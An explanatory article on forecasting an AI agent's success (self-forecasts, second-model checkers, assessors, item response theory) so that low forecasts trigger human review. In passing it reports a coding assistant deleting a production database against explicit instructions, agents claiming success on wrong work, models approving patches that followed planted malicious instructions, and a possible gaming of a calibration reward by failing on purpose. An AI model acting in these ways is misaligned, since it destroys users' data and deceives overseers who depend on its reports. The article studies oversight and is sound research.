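# Third-party forecasts of an AI agent's success as a trigger for oversight

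## What is a third-party forecast of an agent's success, and what can it trigger?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a web browser or a code editor. A third-party forecast of its success is an estimate, made by anyone other than the agent, of the probability that the agent will complete a task, or complete it without doing harm. Whoever deploys the agent can set a rule that a low estimate triggers a response, often a check by a person. People cannot check everything a busy agent produces, so they can use the forecast to choose what to check.

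Suppose a company gives a coding agent a bug to fix. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the bug report and estimates a 40% chance that the agent will fix it correctly. The company sends any job under 50% to an engineer, so an engineer gets this one. The 50% is the trigger threshold and the handover is the intervention.

Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, tested a similar rule at Google. A language model reads a bug's title and description and a note on what the repair agent can do, then answers with one word, success or failure. The probability it assigns to "success" is the forecast. If the forecast is below 0.5, the repair agent doesn't start. Of 174 bugs reported by people, the rule left 39 for the agent, and the share of its attempts that passed a held-out test rose from 11% to 21%. Google's rule only spares developers from reading patches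 that were unlikely to be any good, whereas under the rule in the invented case, a person is called in.

A task is the job, in this case fixing one bug. A run is one attempt at the task by one agent, and its outcome is the final test result or reviewer's judgment. *Continue or Restart?* (2026), a study of 147,002 runs by coding agents, uses the strictest kind of outcome, scoring a run 1 if the final patch passes the test suite and 0 if it does not. Tasks and runs need separate names because agents are partly random. The Google team ran its agent 20 times on each bug and took the share of successes as the agent's real chance of fixing that bug. A forecast of 40% can therefore be exactly right even if the run succeeds.

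### The choices behind any such rule

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that a forecast can come from people, the system itself or an external model. The system's own estimate is a self-forecast and does not count as third-party. An external model can be a simple statistical one. For example, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) includes one that converts the words of a task into numerical vectors, averages them and feeds the result to a random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees. An external model can also be a language model given a prompt and no special training. A third-party forecast is harder to distinguish from a self-forecast when the forecaster is a second copy of the model that does the work, as in the experiments Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic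 Overconfidence*. Although the second copy did not write the code patch it assesses, it may well overlook the same problems as the copy that did.

A forecast can be made before, during or after the agent's run. Before the run, it can draw only on the task, but it can prevent a doomed attempt altogether. During the run, it can also draw on a partial record of what the agent has tried. Afterwards, it can draw on the finished patch, but it can only save the reviewer's time or prevent the damage from accepting a bad patch. Kaddour and colleagues match these three times, in order, to decisions about whether to commit resources, whether to stop or call a human, and which patches a human should review. More evidence does not guarantee a more accurate forecast. In the example that opens their paper, the patch fails even though the estimate rises from 72% before the run to 78% during it and 92% after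 it, and another copy of the model, instructed to look for faults, still gives 85%.

A forecast must also specify the outcome it predicts. This is usually success, but an agent can do what its user asked and cause harm on the way, or fail harmlessly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions. The paper excludes safety from its overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe among many uneventful runs. Safe completion means that the agent does the task as intended and takes no unauthorised or harmful action on the way. It is a stricter target than either success or harmlessness alone.

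Some systems judge only whether the agent's next action, such as a command that deletes a directory, is dangerous, rather than forecasting the whole task. If each action has a 99.9% chance of being harmless and the risks are independent, a run of 100 actions still has nearly a one in ten chance of containing a harmful one. A monitor can also be right to approve every action in a run that leaves the bug unfixed. Good results on single actions are therefore weak evidence about forecasts for whole tasks, and vice versa.

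*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for forecasts of language models' answers, mentions three responses to a low forecast: rejecting the input, redirecting it to a more reliable system, or putting a human in charge of it. Once an agent is at work, its operator can also issue a warning, roll back the last few steps, halt the run or start a fresh one. Which response makes sense also depends on whether it would help. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) counts a missed call for help as an error only where the help would have improved the result. For example, a 40% forecast that an agent will fix a bug is a poor reason to send the bug to an engineer if no engineer could fix it either.

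### Scoring a forecaster on ten invented runs

In the table below, six runs succeed and four fail. Three forecasters each gave a probability of success for every run, and the last four rows show their scores.

| Run | Outcome | Coarse forecasts | Inflated forecasts | Constant forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | success | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | success | 80% | 95% | 60% |
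| 4 | success | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | failure | 80% | 85% | 60% |
| 6 | success | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| 7 | success | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| 8 | failure | 40% | 85% | 60% |
| 9 | failure | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | failure | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Brier score | | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Misses at a 50% threshold | | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| False alarms at a 50% threshold | | 2 | 0 | 0 |

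The base rate is the share of all runs that succeed, which is 60% here. The constant forecasts give every run that same 60% chance of success, whatever its details.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the five runs with a coarse forecast of 80%, four succeeded; of the five at 40%, two did. The coarse forecasts are therefore perfectly calibrated on these runs, and so are the constant ones. The inflated forecasts average 88.5% against a true rate of 60%. (Ten runs could never establish calibration in practice. Researchers sort a large number of forecasts into bins and average the gap between forecast and success rate, a figure known as expected calibration error.)

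AUROC measures ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score (here, a lower forecast of success) than a randomly chosen success. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. The coarse forecasts order 12 pairs correctly and two incorrectly, and tie on ten. Counting each tie as half, as the formula in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) does, gives 17/24, or 0.71. The inflated forecasts order every pair correctly and score 1. The constant forecasts tie on every pair and score 0.5, which is chance. The treatment of ties matters when forecasters favor round numbers. Rabanser and colleagues' formula gives no credit for ties, which would lower the coarse forecasts' score to 0.50.

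The Brier score comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome,

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the forecast for run i and yᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. A 40% forecast costs 0.36 if the run succeeds and 0.16 if it fails. The inflated forecasts rank the runs perfectly and still score worse than the constant 60%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, split the score in a way that explains this: miscalibration, minus discrimination (the credit for telling runs apart), plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the base rate. The uncertainty term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three forecasters. The coarse forecasts have no miscalibration and earn 0.04 for discrimination,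 hence 0.20. The inflated ones earn the full 0.24 for discrimination and then lose 0.28 to miscalibration.

Brier scores depend on the base rate, which makes them hard to compare across agents, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out. If an agent succeeds in 95% of its runs, a forecaster who always answers 95% scores below 0.05 without distinguishing the runs that succeed from those that fail. The problem is worse for forecasts of rare harms.

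Forecasts produce misses and false alarms only once a threshold is set. A miss is a bad run or action that the forecaster lets pass, and a false alarm is a good one that it flags. At a threshold of 50%, the coarse forecasts flag runs 6 to 10. They catch three failures, miss the one in run 5 and raise two false alarms. The inflated forecasts flag nothing at 50%, but at 87% they catch all four failures with no false alarms.

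Papers that count a success as the "positive" case use "false positive" for what is called a miss above. Cambronero and colleagues, for example, report a false positive rate of 16.5%, which is the share of unfixable bugs that their rule let through to the agent. Their percentages also imply that the rule raised false alarms by turning away about 30 of the 47 bugs that the agent could fix at least once in 20 tries.

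A forecaster can be well calibrated without ranking outcomes well, and the reverse is also true. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a forecaster that gives every failure slightly under 0.5 and every success slightly over it, so the order is perfect but the probabilities are close to worthless. In practice, poor ranking is the more serious fault, because anyone with a record of past outcomes can rescale inflated forecasts, but rescaling cannot create an ordering that was never there. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled one model's estimates of whether finished patches were correct. The calibration error fell to 0.01 but the AUROC stayed at about 0.58, so the result was close to the constant column of the table. The Google team accordingly required only that likelier fixes get higher scores, not strict calibration, and picked its threshold on a separate set of bugs.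 Calibration matters more when somebody uses the 40% as a literal probability to decide whether a task is worth the cost of an engineer's afternoon.

A forecaster may predict which tasks an agent is more likely to complete without predicting which attempts at the same task will succeed. Suppose runs 1 to 5 are attempts at one bug and runs 6 to 10 are attempts at another. The coarse forecasts then reflect only which bug is easier. Their pooled AUROC, over all ten runs, is 0.71, but their within-task AUROC, among attempts at the same bug, is 0.5. Such forecasts can help decide which bug an engineer should take, but not which of five attempts to abandon. This is why *Continue or Restart?* measures prediction both across tasks and within them.

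### The assessor, and the case for predictability

The idea of a dedicated outside forecaster for AI systems goes back to Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*. They objected that evaluators run a system on thousands of test problems and then reduce the results to an average. They proposed using those results to train a second model, the assessor, which estimates the probability of a result r for a system with profile π in a situation μ, and they wanted every deployed AI system to come with one. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) adds that an assessor should ideally be independent of the system, and that it predicts before the system runs, whereas a verifier checks the output. Google's forecaster resembles an assessor but isn't strictly one, since its makers wrote a prompt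 for it and did not train it on the agent's record. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes an early application to language models, which used a small model to reject almost half of the inputs a larger model would have failed on, before the larger model ran.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the broader argument that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. Its main example compares six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can look at the route or the weather and decide whether to go. Two others fail in no discernible pattern. Nearly everyone would prefer a car with known weaknesses, but because the averages are equal, the example shows only that predictability is worth having when it requires no loss of average performance. Pacchiardi and colleagues construct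 a harder case, in which one system is right 66% of the time and another only 50%, but the weaker system's assessor has a Brier score of 0.029, against 0.132 for the stronger system's. If the user can tolerate only a few percent of errors, the weaker system is the better choice, because the user can safely let it act on more tasks.

The argument has limits, some of which its proponents acknowledge. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so predictability cannot be the only goal. The preference for the weaker system also assumes that the rejected tasks can be handled another way. If no engineer is free, or the foggy journey has to happen anyway, advance warning of failure is much less useful. There are also failures that no forecaster can predict. If an agent fixes a certain bug in 70% of its runs, and chance alone determines which ones, the best possible forecast for each run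 is 70%, which still has an expected Brier score of 0.21.

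## Is an outside forecaster better than asking the agent itself?

The easiest forecaster to use is the agent itself, since its operator only has to ask. The agent has read the task and seen every error message, and it may have some internal signal of trouble that nobody else can observe. But it may overestimate its chance of success. An outside forecaster is worth adding if it corrects this bias without losing any inside information the agent may have.

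### How accurate are self-forecasts?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks before they tried it. They turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before predicting the result. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were in general no better at predicting their own success, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as the models became more capable.

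In a second experiment, each model was offered nine work contracts, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. An accepted contract paid $1 if the model solved a coding task and cost it $1 if it failed. The experimenters picked tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. Accepting everything or declining everything therefore earns nothing on average, while perfect foresight earns 50 cents a contract. The model could see earlier contracts and their outcomes. Over 512 series, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made about zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell to roughly half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Yet it got no better at telling which tasks it would fail (its AUROC did not improve). It had in effect applied a stricter cutoff to much the same ranking of tasks. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their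 stated probabilities of success, but those probabilities were too high. This is fairly good news for an operator, who can tighten a threshold without the agent's help.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and gave a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, and then fell below its starting point as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better at the end than after the first step, and reasoning models had no advantage.

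*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests that an agent may gain confidence in a failing run because the software it works in doesn't flag every mistake. It describes an agent that worked in business software and almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. The software raised an error for a bad import or an incorrect field name, but not for a breach of company policy, so a script that ran without errors looked like a finished job.

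Newer models are better calibrated on single questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had a Brier score of 0.251, Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.149 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.103, about the same as the one human tester's 0.105. It is unclear how much of this improvement carries over to a run of many steps.

### A second copy of the same model

Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems whose solutions average 107 lines across about four files. Each agent's forecaster was a second copy of the same model that could read the code but not run it.

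| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Same, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Same, when told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

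All the average forecasts are far above the true rates. The errors are also lopsided, with 62% of the forecasts for failing runs at 70% or higher but only 11% of the forecasts for successful runs below 30%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the gap may be different now.

The AUROCs are close to chance, and they are imprecise because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The experiment therefore can't establish that seeing the finished patch makes a forecast worse, although the AUROC was lower afterwards for all three models. One task, about a browser's dark mode, shows how it could. The forecaster gave 45% beforehand, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting and had no reference for it. After the run, the forecaster saw a plausible patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed.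 By contrast, *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tested eight models as embodied agents (agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings), found that their judgments after a run were more accurate than their forecasts before it in every case, though still generally too high.

Forecasts in the middle of a run were no more helpful. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 17% and GPT's from 67% to 47%. The forecasts fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points against 38), so an operator who halted runs when confidence fell would have been at least as likely to stop a run that would have succeeded as one that would have failed. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

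Telling the forecaster to look for bugs had a larger effect. Another failed patch added one line that was supposed to expose a new book identifier. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer told to look for bugs found that a later function would still drop the field, and gave it 25%. Across all tasks, the bug-hunting prompt lowered Claude's forecasts by 16 points on failing patches and 8 on working ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. The larger drops on failing patches suggest that the prompt helped both models somewhat in telling the two kinds apart, though the gap between the drops is not statistically significant for either model. GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount on both kinds, which simple rescaling can achieve for free. The bug-hunting prompt cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

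Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models favor their own work on 25 tasks. Both models rated GPT's patches as more likely to succeed. GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT did succeed more often over the full 100 tasks, so favoritism isn't needed to explain the pattern. Both models were also too optimistic about each other's patches, so using a different model as the judge did not eliminate overconfidence.

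Where the work appears in the conversation seems to affect a model's rating more than who wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate actions either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had just produced them. For code patches, AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the rating came one turn after the patch and 0.89 when it came in the same response. The ratings rose mostly for incorrect patches. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code if they had just written the patch themselves.

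Using a fresh copy is therefore an easy improvement on asking the agent in mid-conversation, but the improvement may be small. The 0.99 comes from patches written in a single step with the relevant files supplied, so it is not a reasonable expectation for work like SWE-bench Pro. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors across 30 programs, tutorials and scripts, then compared reviewers on F1, which rewards finding errors and penalizes false reports. A new session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, not a significant difference.

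### Does a model know something about itself that outsiders can't?

If an agent has special knowledge of its own abilities, it should forecast its own results better than an equally capable outsider can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this on a broad multiple-choice exam in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict from the question alone whether each of the two would answer correctly. The two forecasters were about equally accurate on each model's results, so neither had an advantage in predicting itself. When they could also see the models' answers, Qwen was better at judging both models' work, apparently because it knew more of the right answers.

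A record of past results also mattered. Xiao and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the questions, answers and outcomes of eight models. It predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. But the record has to be relevant. On a new set of trivia questions, the calibration error of the forecaster trained on eight models rose to 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a forecaster trained on that set. Rescaling its predictions using 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031.

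*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) objects that this kind of test can hide private knowledge, because models tend to get the same questions right. The three models in the main study, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, agreed in this sense on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. An outside model can therefore do well by forecasting its own success and assuming that the other model is similar. To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Their forecasters were probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states as it processes a question. On the full test sets, a probe of the model itself had no reliable advantage over a probe of another model. On the questions where the models' results differed, it had a small advantage for factual questions and none for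 mathematical ones.

The difference between subjects makes sense because whether a model remembers a fact depends on that model, while any reader can see how difficult a mathematical problem is. The study did not cover coding, which probably involves both, since a bug can depend on an obscure library as well as on logic. The advantage is of limited use to an operator. It was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC on two of the factual datasets when the comparison included a 32-billion-parameter model, and an operator has to forecast all tasks, not just those on which two models differ.

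Other research also leaves it unclear whether models predict their own behavior better than other models can. Earlier researchers had found that models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models could. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts critics' reply that a model predicts any similar model well, and is most similar to itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found an advantage for self-prediction in one pair of models, but no consistent advantage overall.

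The most recent models are also poor at predicting their own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve entries, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked each how it would behave in nine evaluations, for example how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back. The self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.04 with measured behavior. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. When both were given a model's past results, an outside analyst (the older Claude Sonnet 4) predicted the model's behavior better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19). The frontier models were no better than smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies.

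Most of those evaluations concern conduct, but one measures capability. In it, the average results of other models predicted which subjects a model would do poorly on with a correlation of 0.83. The model's own forecasts reached 0.43, even though it could see the test questions. An operator who has results from comparable agents on comparable tasks can probably learn more from them than from anything the agent can report about itself.

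Still, an agent's internal states can hold information that its output lacks. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained probes on the internal states of three small open models working with a command line, a database and Python. Across the nine combinations of model and tool, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84, compared with 0.58 to 0.80 for the best method that used only the probabilities of the agent's output. Because these scores are pooled, they may partly reflect task difficulty. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have.

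### Training an agent to forecast its own failure

Untrained self-forecasts may simply be a poor test of what an agent could learn. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, while it played ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. In each of 120 rounds, the agent attempted four tasks six times each and stated a confidence c with every action. Once an attempt ended, with Y = 1 for success and 0 for failure, each of those confidences earned a reward of

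1 − (c − Y)²,

on top of the reward for completing the task. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is highest at c = p. (An agent could also collect this reward by failing on purpose and forecasting it, but the reward for success works against that.)

Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. As Hathidara points out, much of this drop came from the agent learning the base rate. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, in a game where 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The ranking improved less, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control that rewarded only the correct format reached 0.71.

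Nearly all of the gain came from recognizing which tasks would fail. Within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, which was not a significant change. In a second game, TextWorld, within-task AUROC improved over the first three steps.

Hathidara did not train an outside forecaster on the same runs, so we don't know whether the agent was the best model to train. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that an outside forecaster with the same record might do as well. Training an outside forecaster also has the practical advantage of not changing the agent. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behavior, that behavior changed, and the forecasts partly described how the models had behaved before training.

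### What a second model adds

A fresh copy of the agent lacks the original conversation but has the same weights. A different model from the same developer has other weights but may have learned from much of the same data, and a rival developer's model probably has less in common with the agent. The forecaster's value depends mainly on whether it errs on the same cases as the agent or any other checker already in place.

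Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic. Suppose that two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all bad work, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. In the invented example below, the first checker accepts 20% of bad patches. The correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues, who measured 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using one type of probe on 15 open models that judged true and false claims.

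| Second checker | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Bad patches that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Fully independent errors | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |

Choosing a second checker from a different model family helps a little, but halving its miss rate helps more. In measurements with one type of probe, both checkers accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of probe, same-family pairs did slightly better.

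Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a clearer benefit from mixing families. They had 37 models check solutions to problems from nine benchmarks and measured how much more often accepted solutions were correct than solutions overall. Checking by a different family helped most and self-checking least, and the benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. This is compatible with Gorbett and colleagues' finding, because their models judged claims that neither had written, whereas Lu and colleagues' self-checking models had to catch their own mistakes. A forecaster that reads an agent's patch is closer to Lu and colleagues' setup. They also suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from self-checking because they have already checked their own work. Qwen3 models did so unprompted in 96% of their outputs.

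Song's experiment, which used more recent models, shows how hard it is to separate independence from skill. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written the 30 pieces of work. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one Claude review and one by GPT-5.4, another developer's model, found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may just have been a good reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw output, so the comparison deserves some caution.

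Outside forecasters may be growing less independent of the agents they assess. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were most correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. On one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More capable forecasters should still miss fewer failures overall, but the failures they do miss are increasingly likely to be ones that every model misses.

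Agreement between models can be misleading. When Kaddour and colleagues converted the forecasts made before the run into predictions of success or failure, their three models agreed on 87% of the tasks but were right on only 13% of those. Gemini predicted success almost every time, so when the models agreed, they were mostly all predicting success. With the bug-hunting prompt, used after the run, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. An operator can therefore get some useful disagreement by changing the prompt rather than the model.

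A human forecaster is less like the agent than any language model is. The human may still share some of the agent's errors, though, because they read the same tidy patch and confident notes, both written by the agent.

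## How well can failure be forecast before the agent starts?

Before a run, a forecaster has only the task description, the files the agent will work on and the record of earlier tasks. A tidy patch can't mislead it, because the agent hasn't written one yet. A forecast from this material is the same for every attempt at a task, so it can identify hard tasks but can't predict which attempts will fail.

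### Building an assessor

The usual tool at this stage is an assessor, and *100 instances is all you need* sets out the steps for a single language model. The builder collects questions that the model has already answered and marks each answer right or wrong. Next, the builder turns the text of each question p into a list of numbers, f(p). These can be simple word counts or an embedding, a vector designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The builder then picks a type of classifier, h, and adjusts its settings φ to minimize

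Σ ℓ(h_φ(f(pᵢ)), zᵢ),

where zᵢ is 1 if answer i was right and 0 if it was wrong, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the outcome. Finally, the builder tests the classifier on questions held back from training. For an agent the steps are the same, with tasks in place of questions and runs in place of answers.

The held-back tasks have to be new, because an assessor tested on near-copies of its training tasks will look better than it is. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, guards against this by holding out whole families of similar tasks when it tests its forecasting formula.

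### Rating what a task demands

Embeddings mostly capture a task's topic rather than its difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a language model uses written rubrics to rate each question on 18 demands, from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven are abilities such as logical reasoning, five are branches of knowledge, and two are how unusual and how long the question is. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, since guessing is easier on a multiple-choice question than on an open one.

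The researchers trained a random forest for each of 15 language models to predict the model's success from these 19 numbers, using 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They compared this approach with a random forest that used embeddings and with a small Llama model fine-tuned on the question text. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models, with the calibration error in brackets.

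| Assessor | New questions, familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, fine-tuning ranks the questions as well as the ratings do, but it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model. Once the ratings exist, the random forest takes four seconds on a laptop. The ratings are most useful on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the embeddings are no better than chance. The embedding-based assessor had probably learned which subjects went with easy benchmarks, which doesn't help when the benchmarks change.

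Even the ratings predict less accurately on unfamiliar benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. These models are now old and were answering questions rather than working as agents, so the results are better evidence of which features to use than of how accurate forecasts for agents would be.

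### Item response theory

Examiners had a similar problem long before AI. They wanted to compare students who had sat different papers, so they needed to separate the ability of the student from the difficulty of the question. Item response theory does this by putting both on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

An agent has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. Nobody observes ability or difficulty directly, so software searches for the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable.

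*CWE-bench* (2026) applies the model to agents that made four attempts at each of 250 computer security tasks. For the task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agents. The other two rows below follow from the formula, in which each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7.

| Task | Strongest tier | Middle tier | Weakest tier |
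|---|---|---|---|
| Median difficulty | 77% | 61% | 42% |
| One unit harder | 55% | 37% | 21% |
| Two units harder | 31% | 17% | 9% |

With a trigger threshold of 50%, a company using a middle-tier agent would let it try the median task and give the two harder ones to a person. With a top-tier agent, the company would give a person only the hardest task.

The formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for all agents, so it can't represent an agent that is good with databases and bad with web pages. It also can't forecast success on a task that no agent has tried, because that task has no estimated difficulty. The second problem is bigger for an operator, since nearly every incoming job is new.

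In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predict the difficulty of new tasks. They first fit the Rasch model to published results. They then hold the estimated difficulties fixed and fit a linear formula that predicts them from features of the tasks. The features are embeddings and 15 ratings by a language model, such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires. For a new task, they put the predicted difficulty and the agent's known ability into the Rasch equation. The AUROCs below are for held-out tasks from four coding benchmarks.

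| Information about the task | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement, rated by a language model | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| All features | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Difficulty estimated from actual results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

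The commonly quoted figure for SWE-bench Verified, 0.841, comes from forecasts that use the reference solution and the tests as well as the problem statement and the repository. A benchmark designer has all of these, but a company that has just received a bug report has no solution and often no test for the bug, so it could expect something closer to 0.786. On GSO, a set of tasks about making programs faster, the problem statement did not improve on a forecast based on the agent's average alone. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also reports that fixed properties of a task predict success without any language model's ratings, but some of those properties again come from the finished patch.

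### How much of the score is about the task?

The top row of that table should look odd. An assessor that knows nothing about the tasks ought to score 0.5, and here it scores around 0.7. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, explain why. AUROC compares a success, by agent a on task t, with a failure, by agent a′ on task t′. The assessor orders the pair correctly if

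abilityₐ − difficultyₜ > abilityₐ′ − difficultyₜ′.

If an assessor gives every task the same difficulty, its AUROC is the probability that, given a random success and a random failure, the success came from the stronger agent. In a dataset of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 agents, this gives an AUROC of 0.715. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raises the AUROC to 0.806, even though the assessor still can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

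The results in *Agent Psychometrics* overstate how useful the forecasts would be to an operator with only one agent, though it isn't clear by how much. Such an operator gains nothing from knowing that some agents are better than others.

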